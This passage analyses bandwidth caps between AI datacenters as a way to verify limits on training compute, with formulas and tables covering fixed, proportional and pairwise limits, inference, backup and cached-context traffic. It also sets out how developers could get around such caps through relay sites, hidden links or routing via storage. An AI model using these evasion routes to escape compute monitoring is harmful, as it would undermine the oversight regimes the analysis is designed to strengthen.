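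The Llama calculation shows why. Each of its 128 pods has 128 GPUs and sends 131 GB/s, or 8.2 Gbps per GPU. If the developer instead divides the same 16,384 GPUs between two sites, each site still sends about 131 GB/s because it still has one set of gradients to exchange. But 8,192 GPUs now share that traffic, so the requirement per GPU falls by a factor of 64, to 128 Mbps.

Traffic from requests and answers does not fall in the same way, because each GPU still handles the same number of tokens. With the Llama numbers, training needs 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference when the units are pods, and 24,000 times as much when they are two large sites. Higher estimates of inference traffic narrow this gap considerably.

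Lucid Computing's design has two further protections that do not carry over to links between datacenters. First, each pod has enough memory to run current models but not to hold everything needed to train a much larger one, so several pods would have to work together on every training step. A site with 100,000 accelerators, however, has room for many full copies of a model. Second, a router sends each request to a random pod, which makes it hard for one pod to pass intermediate results to a chosen partner, but a fiber link between two sites always delivers data to the same place.

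A pod limit also covers traffic that a link cap would leave alone, such as data moving between racks or from a site's own storage, so a link cap is less disruptive. A link cap is easier to inspect too. A site with 100,000 GPUs in racks of 72 would need about 1,400 limiters under a pod rule, but Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026) that only a few fiber connections leave a datacenter, and that equipment installed there can observe everything that enters or leaves, provided the site has no other connections.

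### Requests and answers

The traffic needed to serve users depends on how many tokens a site processes and how many bytes it sends per token. Inference needs only the forward pass, so a site that sustains c FLOP/s on a model with N active parameters can process at most c/(2 × N) tokens per second. Doubling the compute or halving the number of active parameters doubles the traffic.

Lucid Computing sized its cap this way in an appendix it generated with Anthropic's Claude. The example is a rack of 72 GPUs running a model with 6 trillion parameters, 400 billion of them active. At a sustained 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the rack can read about 450,000 tokens per second. At four bytes per token, that is 1.8 MB/s of text, or 5 to 6 MB/s after tripling to allow for encryption, web formatting and repeated transmissions.

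Images take more data than text, at 50 to 150 bytes per token, and could raise incoming traffic to 30–60 MB/s. Outgoing traffic is smaller. The rack generates about 100,000 tokens per second, or 1 to 2 MB/s of text, and would send around 10 MB/s if it returned embeddings (long lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text). The recommended cap of 125 MB/s is about twice the worst case, so images and spare capacity account for nearly all of it. The cap allows 14 Mbps per GPU, while incoming text alone would need about 0.6 Mbps.

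Cankaya gets a higher estimate for text by considering the format companies use to deliver answers. Many services send each token in a separate message that repeats the model's name, the time and several other fields. In Cankaya's example, the message for the word "Hello" is 228 characters long. At an assumed 250 bytes per token, a group of 256 GPUs that writes 385,000 tokens per second sends about 0.77 Gbps, and a datacenter with 200,000 GPUs sends about 600 Gbps.

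The four estimates of text traffic use quite different assumptions:

| Estimate | Tokens per second per GPU | Bytes per token | Traffic per GPU | 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-based calculation | 313 | 2.1 | 0.005 Mbps | 0.5 Gbps |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 10,000 | 2 | 0.16 Mbps | 16 Gbps |
| Lucid Computing, incoming text | 6,250 | 12 | 0.6 Mbps | 60 Gbps |
| Cankaya | 1,500 | 250 | 3 Mbps | 300 Gbps |

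The highest of the four figures is over 500 times the lowest. Three of them exceed the 0.8 Gbps that the Llama-based calculation would allow a site of this size. That limit might have been workable for the system it was based on, but it is too strict for current inference.

An operator could avoid much of the difference by removing the repeated fields before sending answers between sites and restoring them before they reach the user. Sending two bytes per token instead of 250 would reduce Cankaya's 300 Gbps to 2.4 Gbps. The number of tokens per GPU is harder to reduce without serving fewer users, and it will rise as chips get faster and models more efficient. So traffic from requests and answers is proportional to compute, but the amount per accelerator is not constant.

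The amount of user traffic a link cap must allow depends on which links it covers. Most users reach a datacenter over the internet, and their requests need not pass through another AI datacenter. If the cap applies only to links between AI datacenters, it has to allow only the requests that one datacenter forwards to another. But if it covers everything a datacenter sends, to stop developers from routing training traffic through a third location, it must also allow all the answers sent to users.

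That is feasible at Cankaya's estimate of 3 Mbps per GPU, since two-site training in the Llama example needs about 40 times as much. To test whether monitoring would remain affordable, Cankaya also considers a case where real traffic at a datacenter's boundary is 100 times higher than the estimate. For 100,000 GPUs that would be 30 Tbps, more than three times what ordinary training needs in the two-site example. Cankaya offers this as a stress test, not a forecast, but it means a regulator should measure real traffic before capping everything a site sends.

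### Model copies and backups

To serve a model, a site needs a copy of its parameters. The size of that copy depends on the number of parameters and the bytes used for each, not on how many accelerators the site has. Lucid Computing's 6-trillion-parameter model takes up 6 TB at one byte per parameter. A site has to receive the model only once, because it can then distribute the model over its internal network.

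A limit proportional to compute therefore treats small sites harshly:

| Limit | Time to receive 6 TB, 1,000 accelerators | Time to receive 6 TB, 100,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| 0.008 Mbps per accelerator | 71 days | 17 hours |
| 14 Mbps per accelerator | 58 minutes | 35 seconds |
| 100 Gbps, fixed | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |

Under the strictest limit, a small site could not keep up with new models, even though it poses less of a training risk than a large one. Pods had the same problem in the Llama-based calculation, since a pod limited to 1 Mbps would need about 75 days to load Llama. The suggested remedy was a physical switch that periodically gives each pod its normal high-speed connection, for example every 48 hours.

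Such a window could let a lot of training traffic through. In one hour, a 400 Gbps link can send 180 TB, or 90 full sets of updates for a model with a trillion parameters. Exempting a set number of bytes for each new model would be safer than exempting a period of time.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest another option, in which the operator first loads the model onto a server that the inspectors trust. The inspectors check that the operator may use the model before it goes to the cluster at full speed. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also note that loading a model moves data in one direction, while training moves it in both. An inspector could use that difference to recognize a model copy without reading its contents.

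Some AI companies already limit outgoing data to make their models harder to steal. A thief has to move hundreds of gigabytes out of the datacenter to steal a frontier model, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Anthropic's security measures include limits on outgoing bandwidth. So at least one large company can serve customers while restricting what leaves its systems. But preventing theft requires a stricter limit than preventing ordinary training. Ten hours per batch would be far too slow for training, but a ten-hour transfer would barely hinder a thief, who needs only one copy.

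Datacenters exchanged bulky data long before anyone trained models across them. Slides by the network equipment company 1Finity (2026) list disaster recovery, storage replication and workload migration as the traditional uses of links between datacenters. This traffic depends on how much data a company stores and how often the data changes. A site that backs up a petabyte a day elsewhere uses 93 Gbps on average, whether it has 1,000 accelerators or 100,000. Backups can usually wait for a quiet period, but not indefinitely. A company that stores a lot of video could need more bandwidth for backups than for answering requests.

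An operator could avoid part of the problem by sending backups to an ordinary storage facility instead of another AI datacenter, since a cap on links between AI sites would not affect those transfers. The rules would also need to stop AI sites from exchanging training updates through the storage facility, for example by limiting how quickly one site can retrieve what another has stored.

### Moving cached context

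A language model answers a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes the entire input and stores intermediate results for each token in what is known as the key-value cache. During decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time, reading the cache at every step. Prefill mainly needs fast computation, while decoding mainly needs fast memory, so a company can gain efficiency by running them on different chips. If those chips are at different sites, the cache has to cross the link between them.

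*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, shows how large this traffic can be. One group of eight H200 GPUs running MiniMax-M2.5, a model with a conventional design, produces about 60 Gbps of cache when it reads inputs of 32,000 tokens. This grows in proportion to the number of GPUs, so 512 of them would need 3.8 Tbps. The same number running Qwen3-235B, another conventional model, would need 2.1 Tbps.

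Newer hybrid models need much less bandwidth. In Ring-2.5-1T, only one of every eight layers keeps a cache that grows with the input, and 512 GPUs running it would send about 170 Gbps. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, each GPU would send less per second because computation grows faster than the cache, and 10,000 GPUs would send about 1.8 Tbps.

This is still a lot compared with training:

| Use of the link | Rate per accelerator |
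|---|---|
| Cache from MiniMax-M2.5, 32,000-token inputs | 7,400 Mbps |
| Cache from Ring-2.5-1T, 32,000-token inputs | 330 Mbps |
| Cache from Ring-2.5-1T, 128,000-token inputs | 180 Mbps |
| Ordinary training of a dense model at two sites | 89 Mbps |
| Lucid Computing's cap | 14 Mbps |

Even the case that needs the least bandwidth uses twice as much per accelerator as ordinary training at two large sites. The training figure assumes chips faster than the H200 and would be lower on H200s. A cap that let companies move cached context freely would therefore not restrict ordinary training. The large gap the prototype found between inference and training exists only if each request stays at one site.

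Companies do not have to split requests in this way, and *Prefill-as-a-Service* gives a partial estimate of how much they would lose by keeping them together. Its case study sends the longer half of all requests to 32 H200s for prefill, while 64 slower H20s at another location handle the rest of the work. The link between them has a capacity of about 100 Gbps and carries 13 Gbps on average. According to a model based on measured processing speeds, this arrangement answers 54% more requests than 96 H20s alone. H200s cost more than H20s, however, and for equal spending the gain is about 15%. Losing that gain would matter to a company that serves millions of users, but it would fall well short of making inference impractical.

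A company can also recompute the cache at the second site instead of sending it. In *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?*, Prasanna (2026) calculates when this is faster. For a model with 70 billion parameters and an input of about 4,000 tokens, the cache is 10.7 GB if the model uses an older form of attention, the mechanism by which it relates tokens to each other. An H100 running at half its peak speed needs about 1.2 seconds to recompute this cache. Sending it in the same time requires 74 Gbps, so recomputing is faster on any slower link.

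A longer input increases both times equally, so the threshold stays the same. A more efficient form of attention shrinks the cache to an eighth of its size and lowers the threshold to about 9 Gbps. Better models reduce the traffic for each request but also make it worthwhile to move the cache over slower links. Under a link cap, demand for moving cached context might therefore grow as models improve.

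Prasanna works for Lightstorm, a network operator with an interest in selling such links, and the results come from a model that the company has yet to test on a real network. The paper nevertheless includes findings that weaken the case for more bandwidth. At normal GPU prices, recomputing is cheaper than sending. Sending becomes cheaper when GPU scarcity, repeated reuse of the same cache, or both raise the effective cost of recomputing about 5 to 20 times. More efficient attention makes sending competitive sooner. Short requests that return to the site where their cache is stored don't need large links.

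The paper's highest figures are for delivering the cache for one request within 40 milliseconds, which takes 268 Gbps with efficient attention and 2,147 Gbps with the older form. Over long distances, the signal's travel time uses up too much of the 40 milliseconds, so only sites in the same metropolitan area could offer such a service. A cap on links of hundreds of kilometers would therefore not affect it.

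AI agents are a more serious case because their context grows with each step. If an agent uses different models at different sites, the accumulated cache may have to move several times. Prasanna estimates that a 20-step session transfers about 25 GB if 30% of the steps require a move. Ten new sessions per second would need about 2 Tbps. Since agents can usually tolerate a short delay, this traffic is practical even across a continent.

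An operator can reduce cache traffic between sites by keeping each session at one site. Prasanna calculates total demand by multiplying the cache per request by the number of requests and by the share of requests that cannot use a local cache. Raising the share that can use a local cache from 50% to 95% would cut the traffic to a tenth. A link cap gives companies a reason to keep sessions at one site, but it may also prevent them from using spare chips elsewhere when that site is busy.

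A cap should be set above the average rate of the traffic it allows, because requests arrive irregularly and transfers have to queue. In Prasanna's simulation, the slowest 1% of transfers wait about seven times as long as the transfer itself takes when the link is 70% full, and more than twenty times as long when it is 90% full. To keep a link no more than about two-thirds full, an average demand of 10 Gbps needs a cap of 15 Gbps.

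Setting different limits for each direction might allow some of this traffic. When one site does all the prefill and the other all the decoding, almost all the data flows one way, whereas data-parallel training requires both sites to send large updates. A rule could allow a fast connection from the first site to the second and a slow one back, which would permit the transfer of cached context but slow synchronization. But it would also allow reinforcement learning across the two sites, because the first could send new versions of a model to the second, which would need to return only the text it had generated. None of the four proposals works out such a rule, although Lucid Computing and the Llama-based calculation state their limits separately for each direction.

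### Which traffic grows with compute

This example compares the kinds of traffic at a small site and a large one. It uses Cankaya's estimate for answers, one 6 TB model copy a day, and a petabyte of daily backups. For cached context, it assumes that every accelerator reads long inputs for another site at the lowest of the rates above.

| Traffic | 1,000 accelerators | 100,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
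| Requests and answers | 3 Gbps | 300 Gbps |
| Model copy, spread over a day | 0.6 Gbps | 0.6 Gbps |
| Backups, spread over a day | 93 Gbps | 93 Gbps |
| Cached context | 180 Gbps | 18,000 Gbps |
| For comparison: ordinary two-site training | 89 Gbps | 8,900 Gbps |

Traffic from requests and answers is proportional to compute and needs only a small fraction of the bandwidth that training does. Traffic from model copies and backups depends on the size of the model and the amount of stored data, so a fixed allowance suits it better. At the large site, a fixed allowance adds little to the bandwidth training could use. At the small site, an allowance large enough for backups would also allow ordinary training with another small site. Whether that matters depends on how many small sites a developer could connect.

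Cached context is also proportional to compute, but no single data-rate limit can allow all of it through while still restricting ordinary training. A regulator would have to ask companies to keep most requests at one site, or permit transfers of cached context separately and inspect them. The first option is simpler, and on Moonshot AI's figures a company would get around 15% less inference capacity for the same money. The loss could be larger for agents that repeatedly move between sites, but nobody has measured it yet.

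## Fixed limits: one data rate for every link

A fixed limit gives every site the same maximum data rate, such as 100 Gbps, whatever the site's size. If the limit covers everything a site sends, it caps the combined computing speed of all the sites in one training run. If it applies separately to each pair of sites, a developer can raise that cap by adding sites.

No published proposal derives these two results, but both follow from rearranging the formula for R, the rate at which each site must send data to stay fully busy.

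### A limit on everything a site sends

Let W be the limit on a site's total outgoing traffic, in bytes per second. The sites stay fully busy as long as R is no higher than W:

(v × b × s × n × c) / (6 × B × H × q) ≤ W.

Moving everything except n × c to the right-hand side gives

n × c ≤ (6 × B × H × q × W) / (v × b × s).

The left-hand side is the combined compute of all the sites. In the two-site example, the batch is 60 million tokens, each gradient takes 2 bytes, and v, s, H and q equal 1. A limit of 100 Gbps, or 12.5 × 10⁹ bytes per second, then allows

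n × c ≤ (6 × 60,000,000 × 12.5 × 10⁹) / 2 = 2.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

That is 2,250 accelerators at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each. A developer can still link two sites of 100,000 accelerators, but they will train no faster than 2,250 accelerators would, because the link limits the speed of training. Adding sites slows training slightly more. With ten sites, v rises to 1.8 and the run is as fast as one on 1,250 accelerators.

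A regulator can set this kind of limit to match a ceiling on site size, because both restrict the computing speed available to one training run. If the law allows up to 100,000 accelerators at a site, then at 4.4 Tbps, linked sites of any size can together train about as fast as one site at the ceiling, and at any lower limit they are slower. Letting small sites train together at full speed therefore does not get them around the ceiling.

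But the bound depends on the training setup. A batch four times larger raises it fourfold, and one-byte gradients double it. A sparse model with s = 16 lowers it by a factor of 16. If communication can overlap only with the backward pass, as How To Scale Your Model assumes, the 6 in the formula becomes a 4 and the bound falls by a third.

It also assumes data parallelism. With pipeline parallelism, the link carries intermediate results for every token, so a fixed limit restricts the number of tokens processed per second. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the source of the Llama-based calculation, gives an extreme example in which 128 pods share a model 128 times as deep as Llama, but with narrower layers. At 1 Mbps between pods, they could process 12.5 tokens per second. Even with traffic compressed 100-fold, the run would be about 2,000 times slower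 than Llama's training.

A pipeline between two sites passes 16,384 numbers per token from layer to layer for Llama 3.1 405B, or about 33 KB, so a 100 Gbps link could carry 380,000 tokens per second. That is enough to occupy about 930 accelerators, less than half of what data parallelism allows. But a model with ten times as many parameters and layers of the same width would occupy 9,300, because each token needs ten times as much computation but the same bandwidth. Larger models do have wider layers, but width grows more slowly than the number of parameters, so a regulator who expects much larger models should calculate the bounds for both pipelines and data parallelism.

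### A limit on each pair of sites

Now suppose that W applies to each pair of sites and that every site has a direct connection to every other. Each site can then send (n − 1) × W in total. Substituting this for W, and 2(n − 1)/n for v, makes n − 1 cancel:

n × c ≤ (3 × n × B × H × q × W) / (b × s).

Dividing both sides by n leaves

c ≤ (3 × B × H × q × W) / (b × s).

This restricts only the compute at each site. With the same numbers as before, each site can have 1,125 accelerators, and any number of such sites can train together at full speed.

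The sites would exchange gradients directly instead of around a ring. With n sites, each site splits its gradients into n chunks, keeps one and sends each of the others to a different site. Each site adds the chunks it receives to the one it kept, then sends the sum to all the others. Each connection therefore carries 2/n of the gradients in each direction. Doubling the number of sites halves both the traffic on each connection and the time a batch takes to compute, so the same link speed remains sufficient.

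The table below shows how a 100 Gbps limit would affect a developer with 200,000 accelerators, depending on how it divides them among sites. The last two columns give the speed of a run across all the sites, expressed as the number of fully busy accelerators that would match it.

| Sites | Accelerators per site | Limit on each site's total | Limit on each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100,000 | 2,250 | 2,250 |
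| 20 | 10,000 | 1,180 | 22,500 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 1,130 | 200,000 |

Under the pairwise limit, the developer can use all its accelerators by splitting them among 200 sites. Building and running so many sites would be awkward, but the network would not be the main expense. The 23 sites in Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt plan would need 253 direct connections. At 100 Gbps each, these total about 25 Tbps, half of what a single pair of fibers carries in that plan.

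The extra sites don't have to do any training, either. Two sites with 100,000 accelerators each need 4.4 Tbps to break even, and a pairwise limit allows only 100 Gbps on the direct link between them. If both also connect to the same 44 small relay sites, each can send the other 4.5 Tbps.

A regulator could compensate by lowering the limit on each pair of sites, but would have to know in advance how many sites a developer might link. With 23 sites, each could link to 22 others, so the limit per pair would have to be 22 times lower than a limit on each site's total. Limiting each site's total avoids having to guess the number of sites, but that limit must be high enough to also carry answers to users.

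### What an inspector has to measure

The practical argument for a fixed limit is that an inspector has to check only one number. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that engineers could deploy simple software monitors and limiters in a couple of person-weeks. The monitors measure how much data moves without revealing its contents. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposes preventing model theft by capping the total data that servers send out, and likewise describes such limits as relatively simple to enforce.

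A regulator can also build the limit into the equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a physical switch for loading models. Inspectors could check the switch's setting on visits and through security cameras, and would not need access to the operator's algorithms, model or data.

Making sure that no other connection exists is harder. Even a hidden radio link as fast as a 5G phone, about 500 Mbps, would defeat a 1 Mbps limit on a pod, so the same paper suggests enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. At a site with a limit of 100 Gbps, such a link would add only 0.5%, but one hidden pair of fibers could carry 500 times the limit. Inspectors would have to rule out hidden connections under any form of link cap.

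A fixed limit still requires some counting of chips, because the law has to define which facilities it covers. The draft treaty that MIRI revised sets the same 25 Gbps limit for everyone but also has thresholds for computing power and memory. A rough count is enough, because inspectors only need to know whether a site is above the threshold. An operator who claims 100,000 accelerators but has 120,000 gains no bandwidth from the lie.

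Exceptions for operators complicate the rule. Sarbakysh and Moskvin would ideally tailor the limit to the number of requests and the size of what the model generates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* would set very low outgoing limits for chips that generate long answers, since they produce text slowly. Tailoring saves bandwidth, but it requires inspectors to verify what the chips are doing, which a single limit was supposed to avoid.

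When Anthropic announced limits on its outgoing data, it called them preliminary and expected to tighten them over time. It also reported that working on the limits forced it to understand how data leaves its internal systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. A regulator would probably need to survey existing traffic in a similar way before choosing W, even if the final rule is simple.

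Another advantage of a fixed limit on each site's total bandwidth is that adding hardware doesn't raise the limit. An operator can fill a hall with old accelerators and still send only 100 Gbps. Under a pairwise limit, however, adding even a small relay site increases the available bandwidth.

Faster chips don't loosen the limit, because it bounds the total FLOP/s of a joint run. If the next generation is twice as fast, half as many accelerators can take part. But larger training datasets allow larger batches, which raise the bound. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also warns that training methods that need less communication could quickly weaken limits on chip networking.

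### A 20-megawatt site and a 1-gigawatt site

Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt plan fits about 1,530 racks of 72 GPUs into 300 megawatts. At that density, a 20-megawatt site would have about 7,300 GPUs and a 1-gigawatt site about 367,000. Sites of about 1 gigawatt already exist. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, at about 1,037 megawatts.

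The table compares two limits on a site's total traffic, again for a dense model and a batch of 60 million tokens. It uses Cankaya's estimate that sending answers to users takes 3 Mbps per GPU.

| | 20-megawatt site | 1-gigawatt site |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to users | 0.022 Tbps | 1.1 Tbps |
| Break-even rate for two such sites | 0.33 Tbps | 16 Tbps |
| Speed of two linked sites at 100 Gbps, compared with one alone | 31% | 0.6% |
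| Speed of two linked sites at 1.6 Tbps, compared with one alone | 200% | 10% |

At a limit of 100 Gbps, neither the two large sites nor the two small ones gain anything from training together. But the large site needs 11 times that rate to send its answers, while the small site needs less than a quarter of it. A limit of 1.6 Tbps is enough for the large site's answers, with some room for busy periods. It still makes a joint run by two large sites pointless, but it lets the two small sites train together at full speed.

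How much that matters depends on the other rules. At 1.6 Tbps, the fastest group of 20-megawatt sites has four sites and is about as fast as 24,000 GPUs. Adding a fifth would slow the group down. A single 1-gigawatt site has 15 times as many GPUs, so if such sites are legal, linking small ones does not get around the ceiling.

It matters more if inspectors watch large sites closely and small ones hardly at all. The four small sites could then train a model that the operator of a large site would have to declare. MIRI considers a similar risk from groups of chips too small to register, and argues that such a network would be discovered because it would need tens of thousands of groups, and any of the technicians visiting them could report it. Four buildings would be much easier to keep secret than tens of thousands of groups, although a 20-megawatt building is harder to hide than 16 GPUs.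 A fixed limit therefore works better if monitoring extends to every site large enough to be useful in a joint run.

Large sites could reduce the data rate they need by compressing what they send. In *Text compression can help secure model weights*, Rinberg and colleagues describe using a language model to predict each next piece of text, so that only the unpredictable part takes up much space. This shrank real chatbot conversations to 18% of their original size, and to 9% when the model had additional training for particular subjects. If the 1-gigawatt site also removed the repeated fields from its messages, its answers would need about 18 Gbps before compression and 1.6 Gbps after.

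A limit of 100 Gbps would then be more than enough for text. But each answer would have to pass through an extra model before leaving the site and again at an outside server, which takes time and computing power. Images and video would need other methods. The small site could send its answers unchanged, so the burden of complying would fall almost entirely on large operators.

A limit chosen for today's largest sites would also soon become too tight if sites kept growing. The computing capacity of the largest AI datacenter has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 1, the largest in September 2024, had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, while Colossus 2 has the equivalent of 1.475 million in Epoch AI's data. A limit of 100 Gbps would give Colossus 1 about 1 Mbps per H100-equivalent and Colossus 2 about 0.07 Mbps.

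If the volume of answers grows in proportion to compute, a site that needs 1.1 Tbps today would outgrow a 1.6 Tbps limit in about four months at that pace. Capping each site's FLOP/s would mostly prevent this, although more efficient models would still produce more text with the same compute. Capping each site's megawatts would not prevent it, because newer chips do more computation per megawatt.

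### Peak rates, hourly averages and monthly volumes

A fixed limit also has to specify a period. A rate of 100 Gbps equals 45 TB per hour or 32 petabytes per 30-day month, but the three versions allow very different short bursts. The next table applies each version to copying a 6 TB model and to training a trillion-parameter model jointly across two sites, each with 100,000 accelerators. It assumes that the operator has installed much faster links under the hourly and monthly versions.

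| Limit | Copying the model | Training across the two sites |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbps at every moment | 8 minutes per copy | One exchange every 160 seconds |
| 45 TB per hour | Seconds per copy, up to 7 copies an hour | 40 seconds of full-speed training an hour |
| 32 petabytes per month | Seconds per copy, up to 5,400 copies a month | 8 hours of full-speed training a month |

Over a month, all three versions allow the same number of exchanges, and ordinary joint training gets about 1% of the bandwidth it needs. Setting the limit as an average therefore makes urgent model copies and backups much easier without allowing more ordinary training in total.

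An hourly average does help a developer who cannot overlap communication with computation. If the limit equals R and applies to the peak rate, the sites would spend as long on each exchange as on each batch, and the run would take twice as long. If it applies to the hourly average, they could finish each exchange almost immediately and lose hardly any time. Averages also suit low-communication methods, whose exchanges are large but infrequent.

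The period over which traffic is counted has to be long enough for the traffic the limit is meant to allow. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest counting total traffic over time as one way to permit model loading, but their alarm at 2 GB per hour would still go off when an operator loaded Llama 3.1 8B, which takes up 16 GB. A monthly limit with the same average rate would allow 1.4 TB, enough for 90 copies of the model.

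A limit on daily volume can still be too loose to prevent theft. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that OpenAI produces roughly 1 TB of text per day and that a frontier model is about the same size. A limit just high enough for that text would let a thief take a complete model in a day, but would allow only half of one exchange for a trillion-parameter model in training.

Peak limits are easier to enforce, because inspectors don't need a record of past traffic if the installed equipment cannot exceed 100 Gbps. But Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider volume much more reliable for alarms, since momentary rates are noisy and a monitor that captures every millisecond would be expensive. A volume limit requires a counter that the operator cannot alter and a way to enforce the limit once the allowance runs out. Cutting the link would interrupt service to users, while a fine at the end of the month might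 come after the developer had finished training.

A regulator could combine a volume limit with a rate limit by allowing 45 TB per hour over equipment that cannot exceed 1 Tbps. Copying a 6 TB model would take 48 seconds. If an operator disabled the counter that tracks hourly volume, two sites with 100,000 accelerators each would still have less than a quarter of the bandwidth they need to break even.

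## Limits proportional to accelerators, computing speed or power

A proportional limit fixes the number of bytes a site may send per arithmetic operation it performs. If the limit is 10 Mbps per accelerator and each accelerator sustains 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a site can send one byte for every 800 million operations. In the two-site example, ordinary training needs one byte for every 90 million operations.

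A fixed limit on everything a site sends caps the total compute of a joint run, while a proportional limit caps the number of sites. The bounds below follow from the formula for R, though no published proposal derives them.

### A limit on everything a site sends

The limit on a site's total outgoing traffic is now k × c, with k in bytes per second for each FLOP/s. The sites stay fully busy as long as

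(v × b × s × n × c) / (6 × B × H × q) ≤ k × c.

The compute at each site, c, appears on both sides and cancels:

n ≤ (6 × B × H × q × k) / (v × b × s).

If a developer links more sites than this, the right-hand side gives the run's speed as a multiple of one fully busy site's speed. For two sites training a dense model with a batch of 60 million tokens and a limit of 10 Mbps per accelerator, it is 0.225, so the linked sites train at 22.5% of the speed of one site. This holds whether each site has 1,000 accelerators or 100,000.

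| Limit per accelerator | Speed of two linked sites | Speed of ten linked sites |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Mbps | 0.23 sites | 0.13 sites |
| 44 Mbps | 1 site | 0.6 sites |
| 89 Mbps | 2 sites | 1.1 sites |
| 200 Mbps | 2 sites | 2.5 sites |
| 800 Mbps | 2 sites | 10 sites |

Google's TPUs already work under something like a proportional limit, because each group of chips comes with its own network cards. How To Scale Your Model gives a minimum of 71,000 tokens per group, so a batch of 2 million tokens can keep at most 28 groups busy. Larger groups would not change that maximum, but doubling the batch would double it.

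### A limit on each pair of sites

If the limit applies separately to each pair of sites, and every site connects directly to every other, each can send (n − 1) × k × c in total. Both n and c then cancel, and the sites stay fully busy as long as

k ≥ (b × s) / (3 × B × H × q).

With a limit proportional to accelerators, the minimum bandwidth per accelerator for full-speed training depends only on the training method. In the example, it is 89 Mbps. Any number of sites of any size can train together at full speed if the limit is at least that high. Under a lower limit, every group of linked sites runs at the same fraction of full speed. For example, a limit of 10 Mbps per accelerator reduces speed to 11%, so nine linked sites train about as fast as one site alone, and a hundred about as fast as eleven at full speed.

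A pairwise limit therefore makes a large joint run expensive without ruling it out. Few companies would buy nine chips to get the work of one, but a government might if it wanted a bigger model than any legal site could train. A limit on each site's total doesn't have this weakness.

### Why site size still needs a ceiling

Neither bound limits the size of a site. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the largest AI datacenter has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. At 10 Mbps per H100-equivalent, the largest site's allowance would grow from 15 to 37 Tbps. Two sites of Hyperion's size would gain nothing from training together, but one alone would be about two and a half times as fast as today's largest site. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends networking limits only in combination with mechanisms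 that track or limit total compute, and a proportional limit requires such a mechanism.

Suppose the law also sets a ceiling of C on the compute at each site. The total compute of a joint run can then be no more than

(6 × B × H × q × k × C) / (v × b × s).

This is the bound for a fixed limit with W₀ = k × C. If every site is exactly at the ceiling, the two rules allow each site the same data rate on its links, so they restrict training equally. With a ceiling of 100,000 accelerators and a limit of 10 Mbps per accelerator, the equivalent fixed limit is 1 Tbps, and two linked sites at the ceiling train as fast as 22,500 accelerators.

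Fixed and proportional limits differ only for sites below the ceiling. Two sites of 10,000 accelerators each could train together at full speed under the fixed limit of 1 Tbps. Under the proportional limit, each site would get 100 Gbps, and together they would train as fast as 2,250 accelerators. The fixed limit is strict enough if regulators only want to prevent training runs larger than one legal site could carry out. A proportional limit also stops small sites from combining, which is useful if inspectors watch small sites less closely.

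A drafter who doubts that the ceiling will hold could use the mixed limit that takes the lower of W₀ and k × c. The allowance would then stop growing at 1 Tbps even if a site grew past 100,000 accelerators.

### One number for small and large sites

The best argument for a proportional limit is that a single number can suit sites of very different sizes. No fixed limit suited both the 20-megawatt and 1-gigawatt sites in the earlier comparison, because any limit high enough for the large site to send its answers also let the small sites train together.

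| | 20-megawatt site | 1-gigawatt site |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to users | 22 Gbps | 1,100 Gbps |
| Allowance at 10 Mbps per GPU | 73 Gbps | 3,700 Gbps |
| Break-even rate for two such sites | 330 Gbps | 16,000 Gbps |

Any limit between about 3 and 44 Mbps per GPU would work for both sites. Lucid Computing's cap of 14 Mbps per GPU falls within that range.

But the range depends on how much text each chip handles, which is rising quickly. For one model, Nvidia advertises up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt from its new Rubin GPUs as from the GB200 systems they follow. If Cankaya's estimate of 3 Mbps per GPU rose in proportion, it would reach almost 28 Mbps, well above a limit of 10 Mbps. The tenfold gain is the manufacturer's best case, and operators could cut the traffic by removing repeated fields from their messages. Still, a regulator would probably have to revisit a limit per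 accelerator after each new generation of chips.

Small sites would still need extra bandwidth for model copies and backups, which don't grow with compute. Adding a fixed allowance of 10 Gbps would double the bandwidth of a site with 1,000 accelerators but add only 1% for a site with 100,000.

### Counting accelerators or computing speed

The law also has to specify the unit of compute. The choice makes little difference when the limit takes effect, because a regulator can convert one unit into another, but it matters more as operators replace their chips and the conversion rates change. The table shows how a site's allowance would change if it replaced each GB200 GPU with a Rubin GPU. The Rubin figures are Nvidia's, while the GB200 figures combine several sources.

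| Denominator | GB200 GPU | Rubin GPU | Allowance after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 1 | 1 | Same |
| 16-bit speed | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1.6 times |
| 4-bit training speed | 10 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 35 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 3.5 times |
| High-bandwidth memory | 187 GB | 288 GB | 1.5 times |
| Share of the facility's power | 2.7 kilowatts | 2.5 kilowatts | 0.9 times |

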